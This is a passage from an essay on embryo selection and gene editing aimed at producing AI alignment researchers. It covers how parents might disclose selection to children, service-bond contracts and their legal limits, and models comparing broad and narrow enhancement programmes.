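The closest evidence comes from families who used donated eggs, donated sperm or a surrogate (a woman who carries a pregnancy for someone else). *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction* (Golombok, Jones and colleagues, 2023) followed British families until the children were 20. It compared 65 of these families with 52 who had conceived without help, using standardised interviews and questionnaires for mothers and young adults. The two groups did not differ in psychological wellbeing or the quality of family relationships.

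The age at which children learned the truth seemed to matter more. According to the University of Cambridge, 12.5% of the young adults whose parents had told them before age seven reported problems in family relationships, compared with 50% of those who learned later. Among mothers, the figures were 7% and 22%.

These percentages rest on very few late disclosures. Ilioi, Blake and colleagues (2016), in *The role of age of disclosure of biological origins*, studied the same families when the children were 14. Of the 56 families who had told their child, only 10 had waited until age seven or later. If eight people who learned late answered the questionnaire at 20 and four reported problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Parents who tell early may also be more open about everything else, which would improve family relationships regardless of when they told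 the child.

The finding of no overall difference also has limits. The study began with 143 assisted families and had lost more than half of them by the time the children were 20. With groups of 65 and 52, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

Ilioi and colleagues had expected families who kept the secret to do worse, but when the children were 14 they found no overall difference between the 31 families who had not told and the 56 who had. In the families who had not told, they could get information only from mothers, because it would have been unethical to question teenagers who did not know. We learn little from this study about how a child who suspects a secret feels, and nothing about how someone who discovers it at 30 feels.

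Late discovery is common among donor-conceived people. In *Perspectives on sperm donor anonymity*, a study of donor-conceived adults in Belgium, 55.7% had learned that they were donor-conceived at 12 or older. Of those who learned late, 16.7% found out by themselves and 19.3% heard it from a third party. Jadva, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *I know it's not normal but it's normal to me*, cite research that links late or accidental discovery to anger, shock and confusion, but they caution that many such studies relied on volunteers, some from support groups.

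### Children related to both parents

Most of this research concerns people who lack a genetic link to one parent. Selected children have no unknown donor to look for, so they don't have that one common source of curiosity and grievance.

Jadva and colleagues interviewed 35 of the British young adults at about age 20. Twenty-one were unconcerned about how they had been conceived, and 14 said it made them feel special. Surrogates had carried five of the 35, who were conceived from their own parents' egg and sperm, and four of those five were unconcerned. The young people in *Assessing the health and development of ART-conceived young adults* all knew about their IVF, most from early in life. One remembered trying to explain "mum's eggs, dad's sperm" to people at primary school because she thought it was "pretty cool". Parents who kept IVF secret were unlikely to join such a study, but it is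 still reasonable to conclude that early disclosure of IVF does little harm.

The advice to start early probably also applies to selection. Ilioi and colleagues explain that children cannot describe how inheritance works until about age seven, but those who hear the story earlier can add to it as they learn more. A four-year-old will not understand a polygenic score, so her parents would have to return to the subject several times.

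We cannot infer from the donor studies how a child would react to learning that her parents had wanted an alignment researcher, because the parents of the young adults in those studies had mostly just wanted a baby. Savior siblings are a closer comparison, but hardly anyone has studied how they feel.

### Hearing about one's own genes

Disclosure might change how well a child performs. Turnwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, tested people's genes and then told them at random that they had a high-risk or a protective result, regardless of their actual results. In an experiment on exercise capacity, with 116 people, those told they were at high risk moved less air through their lungs during exercise than those told they were protected, and their running endurance changed in line with what they had been told. Another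 experiment, with 107 people, found similar effects on how full they felt after eating. People's beliefs about their genes sometimes had a larger effect than the genes themselves.

Turnwald and colleagues measured these effects during a task that followed the news. Longer studies have found much weaker effects. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* pooled six studies of physical activity, with 1,704 participants, and found that telling people their genetic risk had no effect, although most of the studies relied on self-reported activity. In *Effect of Knowledge of Personal Metabolic-Trait SNP Genotypes with Tailored Lifestyle Recommendations*, a trial with 53 overweight or obese young adults, learning about obesity-related genes made no significant difference to weight after 6 or 18 months. These were adults, and a child who grows up with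 such knowledge might respond differently. Still, a brief effect on treadmill exercise is weak evidence that telling children about their genes would change their whole education.

Matthews, Lebowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Pygmalion in the genes?*, studied something closer to intelligence. They asked American adults aged 18 to 25 to imagine that a DNA test had given them a high or a low polygenic score for education. A control group read nothing about scores. People who imagined a low score rated their self-esteem, competence and educational potential lower than the control group did. Their confidence in their academic ability was also 0.62 SDs lower, which puts the average person in the low-score group below about 73% of the control group. Imagining a high score made no significant difference. Matthews and colleagues suggest that most people may already assume their score is above average.

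The participants answered right after reading about an imaginary test, and the experiment did not follow them over time or measure their schoolwork. It also did not compare a low genetic score with other bad news, such as a poor aptitude test result.

If the pattern holds for real scores, telling selected children about their high scores would do little to raise their confidence. The greater risk may be to a sibling conceived without selection. *The geneticization of education and its bioethical implications* notes that companies sell genetic reports on intelligence for less than $10, so the sibling could look up their own score and compare. Other people might compare the scores too. In a second experiment by Matthews and colleagues, participants thought that an imaginary classmate with a low score had less educational potential.

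Selected children can also be disappointed in themselves. By the figures used earlier, if parents with average scores choose the best of ten embryos, their child still has about a one-in-three chance of a below-average IQ. A girl who has always heard that her parents picked the cleverest embryo will probably take that harder than one who knows how weak the prediction was.

### The edited children in China

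Three gene-edited children are publicly known. Twin girls with the pseudonyms Lulu and Nana were born in 2018, and a third child was born in 2019. Donor-conceived children seem to benefit from being told about their conception by age seven. All three edited children are now at least that old, but outsiders do not know what their parents have told them.

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the father had HIV and tried to make their children resistant to the virus. These parents have an unusually difficult story to tell, because a full explanation would reveal the father's infection, which carries a heavy stigma. They would also have to say that the twins' edits did not exactly copy the natural protective variant, that nobody knows the long-term effects, and that the scientist went to prison.

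He Jiankui planned to monitor the children's health until they were 18 and then ask for their consent to continue. In 2022 two Chinese bioethicists, Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng, proposed a special centre that would protect the children and regularly sequence their genomes to look for abnormalities. Some other researchers worried that so much attention would burden the children. In 2023 He Jiankui said that the children were healthy and living normal lives, but no independent source has publicly confirmed this.

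Monitoring makes the edits hard to keep secret. A small child may accept a yearly blood test without much explanation, but a 12-year-old will ask what it is for. At 18, none of the three can meaningfully agree to further tests without knowing about the edits.

### The first children selected by polygenic score

Parents who have used polygenic scores have said very little in public about what they will tell their children. The first child publicly known to have been selected this way is a girl born in 2020, whose parents were trying to avoid disease. Her father spoke to reporters under his own name, so she will be able to read about her selection whatever he tells her. Nobody seems to have surveyed parents who selected for intelligence.

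Many parents may not tell their children. In the British study, all the surrogacy parents had told their children by the time the children were 20, compared with 88% of egg-donation parents and 42% of sperm-donation parents. Surrogacy is hard to hide because the baby arrives without a pregnancy, whereas embryo selection leaves no visible sign. However, parents who selected an embryo have no donor to explain, and some will be proud of their choice.

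The children will in any case know that selection exists. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) describes Nucleus's New York subway ads, with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". A teenager who knows she was conceived through IVF in 2027 may well ask whether her parents bought an embryo test.

### Silence or disclosure

Cheap DNA tests can expose a hidden donor by matching customers with relatives they had never heard of. They are much less likely to expose embryo selection, because a selected child has an ordinary mixture of her parents' genes. If her parents have average polygenic scores and chose the best of ten embryos, her own score will be about

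$$1.54 \times \sqrt{1/2} \approx 1.09$$

SDs above the mean. That is higher than about 86% of people, but one person in seven scores that high without any selection.

Heavy editing would be easier to detect. If a boy has a variant that neither parent carries, he almost certainly did not inherit it, and hundreds of edits could leave many such variants in his DNA. He would have to compare his genome with both parents' genomes to find them.

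Children whose parents keep selection secret may still learn of it from clinic records, old emails or relatives. The couple who want an alignment researcher may also have discussed their plans on a public forum, where their daughter could find the posts.

Secrecy would also deceive the children, as Habermas warned, and it would weaken Benson-Tilsen's safeguard, because grown children cannot object to genetic choices they never learn of. Edited people also have a practical need to know, because they could pass the edits on to their children.

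The case against disclosure is strongest for the parents' hopes about their child's career. A girl who would never have guessed that her parents wanted her to become an alignment researcher may feel indebted or become conceited once she knows. She may also reject the work because they wanted it, as Blake perhaps did with science. If her parents gave up the idea years ago, telling her might burden her for no good reason.

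On balance, parents should tell a child about IVF and selection before she is seven, but they have good reason to wait before telling her that they hope she will work on AI alignment. To a five-year-old, "we had you to help save the world" sounds like an instruction. They should tell her before she chooses specialised courses, because their hope may have influenced their advice by then, and sooner if she asks. Waiting means keeping their hope from her for several years, and no study has tested whether this is better than telling her everything at once. In discussing savior siblings, *Addressing ethical issues related to prenatal diagnostic procedures* similarly raises the possibility that learning the truth at an appropriate age harms neither child.

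Parents behind Benson-Tilsen's motivational firewall will have no hope of raising an alignment researcher to disclose, but their children could still read that the technology's promoters hoped for this. A child should find it easier to dismiss strangers' hopes than her parents', especially if her parents can truthfully say that they never shared them.

### What a non-directive disclosure would say

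Genetic counsellors call advice non-directive if it informs people without steering them. Parents could take this approach with a small child by simply saying that doctors helped to start several embryos and that her parents chose the one that grew into her. When she is about ten, they could add that they used a test meant to predict how easily a child would learn, and that such tests are often wrong. A teenager can understand the numbers and should be able to see her records.

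Parents who had hoped for an alignment researcher could then tell their daughter that they were frightened about AI when they decided to have her, and hoped she might want to help. They should make clear that the hope was theirs, that she owes them nothing for it, and that they will support her just as much if she becomes a cellist. She will judge this by what they do, so if they pay for mathematics camp but complain about the cost of cello lessons, she will know which career they want for her.

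Parents should avoid telling a child that she has a gift and a duty to use it, because this steers her even if they mean it kindly. Discouraging her from working on alignment to prove they are neutral would steer her too. Since learning of a low genetic score seems to do more harm than learning of a high one does good, they should not volunteer her exact percentile or compare it with a sibling's.

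An edited child also needs a list of the changes, an account of what doctors do not know about them, and the right to stop any monitoring once she is an adult. A counsellor independent of the clinic could help, because the child may have questions she would rather not ask her parents. If a sponsor paid for the selection or editing, she should learn who it was, what it hoped to get, and that she has no obligation to repay it.

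## Scholarships and contracts that oblige people to serve

A sponsor who pays to select or edit a child's genes may want some assurance that the child will go on to work on alignment. Governments often pay for a student's education in return for several years of work, and a sponsor could try to make a similar agreement with enhanced people. This obligation is milder than the conscription that Benson-Tilsen rejects, because the person agrees to it and can usually pay to get out of it.

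### The terms of the bargain

The best-studied service obligations send doctors to places that are short of them. *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) reviewed 43 studies of such schemes, 34 of them American, and sorted the schemes into five types.

| Type of scheme | When the person commits | What the person owes |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship requiring service | Before or early in training | Service |
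| Loan requiring service | Before or early in training | Service and repayment |
| Loan with a service option | Before or early in training | Service or repayment |
| Repayment of existing loans | After training | Service, with a payment after each period |
| Direct payment | After training | Service, usually with the money at the start |

Many schemes that require service also let people buy themselves out. The price ranged from half the original sum, without interest, to three times the loan plus interest. The length of service also varies. Most of Singapore's government scholars owe six years, according to the Yale Daily News.

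### Why the ablest people leave first

Suppose someone has $n$ years left to serve and could earn $G$ more per year elsewhere. The buy-out price is $B$, and $M$ is the value, in money, that they put on keeping their promise, protecting their reputation and doing work they like. They gain by leaving if

$$nG > B + M$$

If the price is $250,000, six years remain and $M$ is zero, anyone who could earn at least $42,000 a year more elsewhere would be better off leaving. Someone who could earn $200,000 a year more would recover the price in 15 months. The price is the same for everyone, but outside offers grow with ability, so the contract is least likely to retain the people the sponsor most wants.

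This is a serious problem for alignment, given what AI companies pay. A company that wanted an enhanced researcher could cover the buy-out as a signing bonus. The sponsor could set a higher price, but courts in many countries won't enforce a price far out of proportion to the sponsor's loss, and a very high one would discourage people with good alternatives from signing. That leaves $M$, which depends mostly on whether the person wants to do the work.

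### Singapore's bond-breakers

Singapore pays for some of its best students to attend foreign universities and bonds them to work for the state afterwards. In *Ministerial Statement on Scholars and Scholarship Bonds*, Lee Hsien Loong (1998) put the cost at about S$250,000 per student. Lee, then deputy prime minister, was the son of the prime minister behind the Graduate Mothers' Scheme. He told Parliament that more scholars were breaking their bonds because they had more job offers and many could easily afford to repay.

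The Economic Development Board warned in August 1997 that it would publish the names of people who broke their bonds. Along with the National Computer Board, it then named three students who hadn't even started work. Chng Hee Kok, a member of parliament, told the development board's chairman, Philip Yeo, that scholars who paid what they owed had done nothing wrong. Yeo replied that MPs who thought so should resign. Lee said Yeo was wrong to say this but agreed that a bond is also a moral promise. Applicants tell their interviewers how eager they are to serve, and each one who wins a scholarship takes a chance that another student could have had. Chng later accepted that scholars have obligations beyond repaying the money.

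One well-known bond-breaker, Hector Yee, was studying computer science at Cornell on an NCB scholarship and wanted to do research in computer graphics. He wrote to the NCB, "I work to benefit all humanity, not any one organisation or group of people." Lee answered that Yee owed something to Singapore, which had given him his chance. A sponsor of alignment research would find it harder to give that answer, because it would be using the bond to benefit humanity. A researcher who sincerely decided that other work, perhaps even building AI, would help humanity more could justify leaving by the sponsor's own principles.

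The problem continued despite the publicity. In May 1999, NCB named another computer scientist in a press release (NCB, 1999). It had supported this person's studies at Cornell and Stanford, but they left without serving a day.

Still, most scholars keep their bonds. Lee reported that in the previous five years only 0.3% of the Public Service Commission's overseas scholars had broken theirs before starting work, perhaps partly because the men had to return for national service anyway. Chan (2025), in *Termination of scholarship bonds by Government scholarship recipients*, gave more recent figures that cover all government agencies and include people who leave partway through their service. From 2014 to 2023, the agencies awarded an average of 450 new scholarships a year, and each year about 10 people broke their bonds while studying and 14 while serving. If those numbers are typical, about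 5% of scholars eventually break their bonds.

That rate is low, but these students had competed for the scholarships and knew they were promising to join the public service. The figures also don't show whether the 5% included the most able students, which would matter a lot to a plan that depends on a few exceptional people.

### Doctors who promise to serve

Schemes for doctors lose more people. Across 25 schemes, Bärnighausen and Bloom estimated that 71% of participants who were available to serve had finished their service or were still doing it. Individual schemes ranged from 33% to 100%. The share who eventually finished may be slightly lower than 71%, since some of those still serving could have left later.

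Schemes with a buy-out had a rate of 67%, compared with 84% for those without one. The difference was not statistically significant, and only four schemes had no buy-out.

The age at which people commit seems to matter. American state schemes that signed up students had significantly lower rates than those that signed up qualified health workers. Bärnighausen and Bloom find this unsurprising because preferences change. A student who expects to enjoy being a family doctor may become fascinated by a speciality that requires a large hospital's equipment. Someone whose parents had committed her before birth would have had two decades to develop other interests.

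After completing their service, between 12% and 90% of participants stayed in areas short of doctors, but the studies defined staying too differently for an average to be meaningful. Comparisons with other doctors are more useful. In six of seven studies, bonded doctors were less likely than others to stay in the same place, but in 11 of 13, they were more likely to work in *some* area short of doctors. Similarly, a sponsored alignment researcher might leave the sponsor's laboratory but stay in the field.

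It's hard to tell whether the contracts caused any of this, because people who already wanted to serve may be more likely to sign them. Suppose 71 of every 100 bonded doctors serve. If 50 of those 71 would have gone to such places anyway, the scheme adds 21 doctors, and if all 71 would have gone, it adds none. Every study in the review was observational, and Bärnighausen and Bloom conclude that the evidence can't show whether the schemes increased the supply of health workers.

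The review also excluded schemes for research posts, because medical researchers often have very different motives from people who treat patients. It therefore offers only indirect evidence about alignment.

### Officers who can't simply resign

Bärnighausen and Bloom also excluded military schemes, reasoning that armies control their members more than civilian employers do. Graduates of the US Military Academy at West Point owe at least five years of active duty. Cadets can leave without obligation during their first two years, but those who leave later may have to serve as enlisted soldiers or repay the cost of their education. The army can also refuse an officer's resignation until the obligation ends. Singapore's officers can pay damages and leave, although its defence minister said in *Reply by Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence Teo Chee Hean* (Teo, 2009) that they have a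 moral duty to serve their full term.

A high completion rate is weak evidence that people want to be there if leaving is nearly impossible. A better test is how many stay once they are free to go, and armies have had to offer incentives to keep them. In 2006 the US Army began offering cadets their choice of branch, their choice of posting or a later place at graduate school if they agreed to serve about three more years.

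### Two contracts worth the same amount

Field (2009), in *Educational debt burden and career choice*, avoided part of the selection problem by using a lottery at New York University's law school. The lottery assigned admitted students one of two financial packages of equal value. Some took out a loan, which the school would repay if they worked in public interest law. The school paid tuition for the others, who had to reimburse it if they did not do that work.

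Students with the tuition grant were roughly a third more likely to take a first job in public interest law. When the school announced the lottery results before students decided whether to enroll, those offered the grant were also about twice as likely to do so. The money was the same in both cases, so people apparently disliked debt even when they could expect someone else to pay it off.

The aid packages influenced which students enrolled in those years, so the results partly reflect self-selection. The lottery also compared two kinds of obligation, so it can't show how many students would have chosen public interest law without one. But it suggests that an alignment sponsor would do better to offer a grant with conditions than a loan it promises to forgive.

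### What the law allows

Courts rarely make anyone work, even an adult who freely signed a contract. This is partly because supervision cannot make a person do a job well. Lee explained to Parliament that if a scholar refuses to serve, the government can only claim money.

American states can't force people to keep working by making it a crime to quit. In Alabama, a farm worker named Alonzo Bailey agreed to work for a year at $12 a month and took a $15 advance. According to the Federalist Society, he left after a month without repaying it, and a court sentenced him to 136 days of hard labour. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama* records that the US Supreme Court ruled for him 7–2 in January 1911, under the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude. *Peonage Cases* notes that the usual remedy for breaking a labour contract is financial compensation.

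International law also limits what a government frightened of AI could do. The International Labour Organization's *C29 Forced Labour Convention, 1930* covers all work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not volunteered for. Losing rights or privileges can count as a penalty. The convention exempts compulsory military service, but only for purely military work, so a government could not easily draft enhanced people into a civilian alignment laboratory. It also exempts work demanded in emergencies that endanger a population, such as floods and epidemics. A government might claim that AI is such an emergency, but demanding a whole research career would stretch the exception a long way.

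Children have more protection than adults. Parents can't sign a contract that obliges their daughter to work when she is an adult, and if she signs one herself at 16, she can generally cancel it when she comes of age. The United Nations' *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery*, adopted in 1956, prohibits parents from handing over a child under 18 for the exploitation of the child's labour. It also bans debt bondage, which includes a debtor securing a debt with the services of "a person under his control" if the work doesn't count towards the debt or has no fixed limits.

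Older law protected children less. In 1821 Indiana's highest court freed Mary Clark, a Black woman who had bound herself to 20 years of service. But it accepted that masters could hold apprentices to their contracts because a master stood in for a parent, a reason that applies only until the child grows up.

A sponsor could try to bind the parents instead, by making them repay the cost of gene editing if their child chose another career. A court might refuse to enforce such a contract. If a court did enforce it, the child would still be legally free to become a cellist, but she would know that her parents could lose their house if she did.

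These rules do little to protect a child's time, because compulsory education does not normally count as forced labour.

### Requiring attendance and getting ideas

A rural clinic can check that a doctor has seen her patients. An alignment laboratory can check that a researcher came to work, ran her experiments and wrote her reports, but not whether she kept thinking about the problem outside work. Major ideas are also so rare that a sponsor would struggle to tell whether a researcher who had none was reluctant or unlucky. Suppose a keen researcher has a 1% chance of a major idea each year and a reluctant one has a 0.2% chance. After six years, 94% of the keen researchers would have had none, compared with 99% of the reluctant ones.

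Prizes would reward ideas instead of attendance, but people would have to judge the ideas, since a computer can't check them the way it can check a mathematical proof.

People under an obligation can do inventive work. Israel's Talpiot programme, founded in 1979, trains a few dozen gifted recruits a year in physics, mathematics and computing, then requires about six more years of service, much of it in military research. It is probably the closest existing model for a bonded corps of alignment researchers. But its recruits compete to get in, and most would have had to do some military service anyway. Their success shows that an obligation need not ruin a willing researcher's work, but it doesn't show that unwilling researchers would do good work.

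Participants seem to be more satisfied when a scheme is well managed. In one study of the National Health Service Corps, the largest American scheme for doctors, only 20% of participants described their experience as positive. In surveys of American state schemes, 71% to 90% said they would sign up again. Bärnighausen and Bloom attribute high satisfaction partly to matching people with places they like and supporting them while they serve. An alignment sponsor could similarly let researchers choose their own problems, though some would choose problems with little bearing on safety.

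An unwilling alignment researcher could also do more harm than an unwilling doctor who moves back to the city. She might approve a weak safety argument because she wanted to finish early, and a company might then release a dangerous system. She would also learn how advanced AI works during her service, and could take that knowledge to a capabilities team when her bond ended.

The best argument for an obligation is that it gets people to try the work. Someone who expects to find alignment dull might discover in her second year that she loves it. The doctors' later careers fit this idea, though they fit self-selection just as well. Two or three years would be enough for a trial, and a longer obligation would mostly keep people who had already decided to leave.

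### An offer to adults or a debt from birth

A sponsor could offer any able adult a scholarship in return for, say, three years of alignment research. She could read the terms, compare them with other offers and decline. Or a sponsor could pay for a child's enhancement and later ask her to work off the cost.

Lee's moral case for bonds supports only the first of these. Singapore's scholars applied, promised to serve and took an opportunity that someone else wanted. An enhanced child hasn't promised anything, and she can't return her genes if she dislikes the terms. Even if no court would enforce the obligation, she might feel bound by it, particularly if a sponsor published the names of those who refused.

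The debt could also push her away from alignment. In *Constrained After College*, the economists Jesse Rothstein and Cecilia Rouse studied a highly selective American university that replaced student loans with grants in the early 2000s. They found that debt led graduates to choose substantially better-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public interest work. An enhanced graduate who believed she owed $200,000 would have a reason to join whichever AI company paid the most, and that job might well be in capabilities. A promise to cancel the debt if she worked on alignment would weaken this incentive, but New York University's loans worked that way and attracted fewer people to public interest law than its grants did.

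A sponsor could make an open offer without enhancing anyone. With $100 million, which is within the range that GeneSmith and kman give for their plan, it could spend $250,000 on each of 400 people who are already adults. If they kept their promises as often as the doctors did, about 280 would serve, and they could start within a few years. Some would have worked on alignment anyway, so the offer would add fewer than 280 people.

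Benson-Tilsen could object that 280 more people of ordinary ability won't solve a problem he thinks is beyond everyone alive. If he is right, the sponsor still needs enhanced people, but it doesn't need a claim on them from birth. It can wait until they are adults and make them the same offer it makes everyone else. The doctors' schemes suggest that the offer should come after training and pay people as they serve, much like an ordinary job with a good salary.

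## Enhancing many people or a chosen few

Even if a sponsor can't hold enhanced people to a career, it can influence how many there are and which families they grow up in. Benson-Tilsen wants to offer the technology to everyone and let the children do as they like. Some people who worry about AI would rather start with their own families, where the children would at least hear about the problem. A government could also run a programme, probably for its own reasons.

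The argument for starting with worried families came up in about 2022, in an online discussion of what to do if AGI takes longer than expected. The person who began the discussion expected that, if AGI is a very long way off, embryo selection would spread gradually and raise everyone's intelligence, speeding up both AGI and alignment. Families who knew about alignment could give alignment a head start by using selection early. If AGI arrives in the second half of this century, the technology won't have time to spread, so nearly all enhanced adults would be the children of early adopters, and who those adopters were would matter a great deal.

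Some parents already screen embryos because they fear AI, according to Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of an early genetic screening company, who described such clients to the Wall Street Journal. The Daily Beast's *Silicon Valley Parents Are Spending $50,000 to Screen Embryos for IQ* quotes him on their hope that "the smarter humans are the ones that make AI safe". Law in Action's *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos* traces this motive to a group of computer scientists in Berkeley who call themselves rationalists.

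### A million births or a thousand

A simple model can compare a large programme with a small one, though all of its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that a useful alignment researcher needs an IQ of at least 160, which is 4 SDs above the mean. If a programme shifts the average of $n$ births upward by $s$ SDs, the number who reach that level is

$$n \times Q(4 - s)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies more than $x$ SDs above its mean.

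Among a million ordinary births, about 32 people are more than 4 SDs above the average. If broad access raises the average by 1 SD, about 1,350 people pass that original threshold, because even a modest rise in the average greatly increases the number of people at the extreme. A small programme that raises 1,000 children by 3 SDs produces about 159 such people. If 0.1% of the 1,350 and 5% of the 159 go into alignment, broad access yields about 1.4 researchers and the small programme about 7.9.

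Most of the small programme's advantage comes from the assumed 5% rate. If its children chose alignment at the same 0.1% rate as everyone else, it would produce 0.16 researchers on average, with an 85% chance of producing none. To match the large programme, the 159 would have to be about 8.5 times as likely to choose alignment as the 1,350. Swedish entrepreneurs and politicians raised their children's chances of following them into those careers about threefold at most.

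The answer also changes with how intelligent a useful researcher has to be.

| Level needed | People from 1,000,000 births shifted by 1 SD | People from 1,000 births shifted by 3 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 SDs (IQ 160) | 1,350 | 159 |
| 5 SDs (IQ 175) | 32 | 23 |
| 6 SDs (IQ 190) | 0.3 | 1.4 |

At 6 SDs the small programme does better even if both groups choose alignment equally often. Supporters of enhancement disagree about which row matters. One argued online that peak intelligence matters much more than the number of geniuses, because somebody has to understand how to control a superintelligence, and extra thinkers help little when nobody can check the solutions. Another participant expected the larger benefits to come from a generally more capable population.

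Neither programme would be likely to produce anyone at 7 SDs, the target Benson-Tilsen set in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He envisions a group that is both very large and strongly enhanced. If the group's average were 6 SDs above today's, about 16% of its members would exceed 7 SDs. Bell curves are least reliable this far from the average, so these figures are useful only for comparing the two programmes.

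### What clinics could supply

No clinic can produce either of these shifts. With a gain of 6 IQ points, the upper estimate given earlier for ten embryos, a million births would produce about 159 people above 4 SDs, and 1,000 births would produce 0.16 on average.

Families worried about AI may start from a higher average IQ. If both parents have an IQ of 130 and genes account for 66% of the variation, about 1 in 1,000 of their children would exceed 160 without selection and about 5 in 1,000 with it. If 5% of those above 160 went into alignment research, 1,000 children born with selection would still produce an average of only 0.25 such researchers.

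Early estimates were higher. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports their estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. They assumed that the embryos' predicted IQs would have an SD of 7.5 points. By the formula used earlier, an SD that large requires a polygenic score that accounts for half of the variance in IQ, but the ceiling now looks like 14%.

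Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger effects from iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. The set-up costs would be high, but a laboratory could spread them over many children, which favours a large programme. The children would be less closely related to their parents than usual and more closely related to one another. This is a drawback for worried families, who presumably want children of their own and may hope to pass on some of their temperament.

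Broad use would take a long time even if the technology worked. *Techno-natalism* (Willy and Faria, 2025) puts IVF deliveries worldwide at more than 500,000 a year. It cites a survey in which 36% of Americans said they would be interested in selecting embryos for behavioural traits if they were already having IVF. If 36% of IVF parents worldwide selected for intelligence, it would take about five and a half years for a million children selected this way to be born.

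To reach most families, though, the technology would have to attract people who don't need IVF. In *Genetic Interventions*, Bostrom shows that opinions can change fast. The share of Americans who said they would use IVF if they were infertile rose from 18% in 1969 to 53% in 1978, after the first IVF birth. Use grows more slowly. In Israel, where the state pays generously for IVF, the share of children conceived that way rose from 1.7% in 1995 to 5.8% in 2021.

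Benson-Tilsen can accept a slow start because he thinks there is probably time. According to Mother Jones (2026), he puts the chance that AGI turns against humanity by 2050 at around 20%.

### Counting the people who build AI

So far the model ignores enhanced people who go into capabilities research. Let $a$ be the share of very able people who enter alignment, $c$ the share who enter capabilities, and $w$ the harm that one capabilities recruit does, measured against the good that one alignment recruit does. With $N$ very able people, the net effect is

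$$N \times (a - wc)$$

which is negative when $c > a/w$. In the earlier illustration, capabilities had twenty times as many researchers as alignment, so one more person there made a twentieth as much difference and $w$ was 0.05. If alignment researchers often duplicate one another's work, or capabilities recruits are unusually productive, $w$ is higher.

| Harm of one capabilities recruit ($w$) | Share in capabilities at which a group with 0.1% in alignment does net harm | The same for a group with 5% in alignment |
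|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 2% | never |
| 0.2 | above 0.5% | above 25% |
| 1 | above 0.1% | above 5% |

Under broad access, with $w$ at 0.05, the effect turns negative once more than 27 of the 1,350 build AI. That is 2%, which doesn't seem high for people of that ability. Among the worried families' children, a larger share could build AI before the effect turned negative, but these children may also be more likely to build it, because they would grow up among technical people, many of them close to AI companies. The reader guessed that one genius in four would join such a company, and a group with that share would break even when $w$ is 0.2.

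The condition $c > a/w$ does not depend on $N$, so making a programme larger can't turn harm into benefit. If 2% of the 1,350 enter capabilities and $w$ is 0.2, the effect is like losing four alignment researchers. With ten million births, it would be like losing forty. Anyone who wants to expand the programme therefore needs a reason to think its net effect is good.

The model leaves out the enhanced doctors, diplomats and security experts who might make AGI less tempting or easier to ban. A million births would produce far more of them than a thousand would, which counts in favour of broad access.

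### Selecting for temperament

Parents could try to improve the balance by choosing embryos for temperament as well as intelligence. In the same online discussion, one supporter of embryo selection proposed a genetic study of "working on x-risk-reduction" that would compare people who reduce existential risk with people who increase it. A company could then score embryos for their resemblance to the first group.

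The proposer called this the most brain-dead solution imaginable and listed several problems with it. Nobody knows whether genes influence this choice of work, and good polygenic scores for most traits need data from half a million people or more. Parents would also have to want such a child, so someone would first have to convince them about AI. The person who started the discussion replied that the forum's readers were already convinced and could be the early adopters.

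Not enough people work on alignment for such a study. In research that compares people who have a trait with people who don't, the useful sample size is roughly

$$\frac{4}{1/N_{\text{with}} + 1/N_{\text{without}}}$$

With 1,000 alignment researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, that comes to about 3,800, less than 1% of half a million. Adding more capabilities researchers could never raise it above 4,000. The score might also reflect differences between the two groups other than concern about safety. If alignment researchers came disproportionately from certain countries or social classes, it would partly measure ancestry.

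The proposer therefore suggested a substitute such as conscientiousness or a tendency to help others, but knew of no research linking either to work on existential risk. Genetic scores for personality are also weak predictors. Many genetic influences on personality seem to depend on combinations of variants, which a score that adds up separate effects can't capture. Another supporter guessed that better models would need data from at least a few million people.

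*Genetic enhancement as a cause area* concentrates on avoiding the "dark tetrad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. It suggests two methods that might work even if adding up the effects of separate genes fails. A laboratory could start iterated selection with parents who score low on these traits, or it could model the first artificial genomes on such people. Copying a whole genome would preserve its combinations of genes. Choosing the parents seems less promising, because each parent passes on only half of their genes, which breaks up many of those combinations.

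Suppose someone did build a score for interest in alignment, and it accounted for 5% of the variation, which would be very good for a trait like this. Choosing the best of ten embryos would shift the child's inclination by about 0.24 SDs. If 0.1% of people normally enter the field, about 0.22% of selected children would. That doubling would help, but the small programme needs an 8.5-fold difference. Selecting for interest would also lower the expected IQ gain, from about 6 points to about 4 if parents weighted the two scores equally and the traits were unrelated.

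Strong editing could do more, but it would limit the child's freedom by shaping what they want. It could also work against alignment, since parents might prefer ambitious children to kind ones. The proposer was very nervous about having governments enforce the choice instead, and concluded that the only workable strategy was to raise intelligence and change the culture the children grow up in. Getting them to work on alignment would then depend on persuasion, which doesn't require genetics.

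### Open access and concentrated power

Benson-Tilsen has practical and political reasons for opening the technology to everyone. Companies already sell embryo screening to prevent disease, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that this gives society a strong claim to equal access once the expensive early development is over. *HIA and X-risk part 1* adds that a society relies on a large majority to restrain the few who break its moral rules. If only a few people can use a technology that makes them more capable, rule-breakers might capture it, or its users might stop following the rules. Giving everyone access also makes the majority better at restraining rule-breakers.

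This is a good argument against deliberately keeping the technology for a few families, even well-meaning ones. It is weaker as a prediction, because people with access to the technology may still not use it. Willy and Faria distinguish being legally free to use reproductive technology from being able to use it. Americans are legally free to use it, but a 2013 estimate put the out-of-pocket cost of IVF above $19,000, and insurance coverage is patchy. Unless governments or insurers pay, the rich will be the first to use the technology even if access is open, and Hsu's clients already include some rich people.

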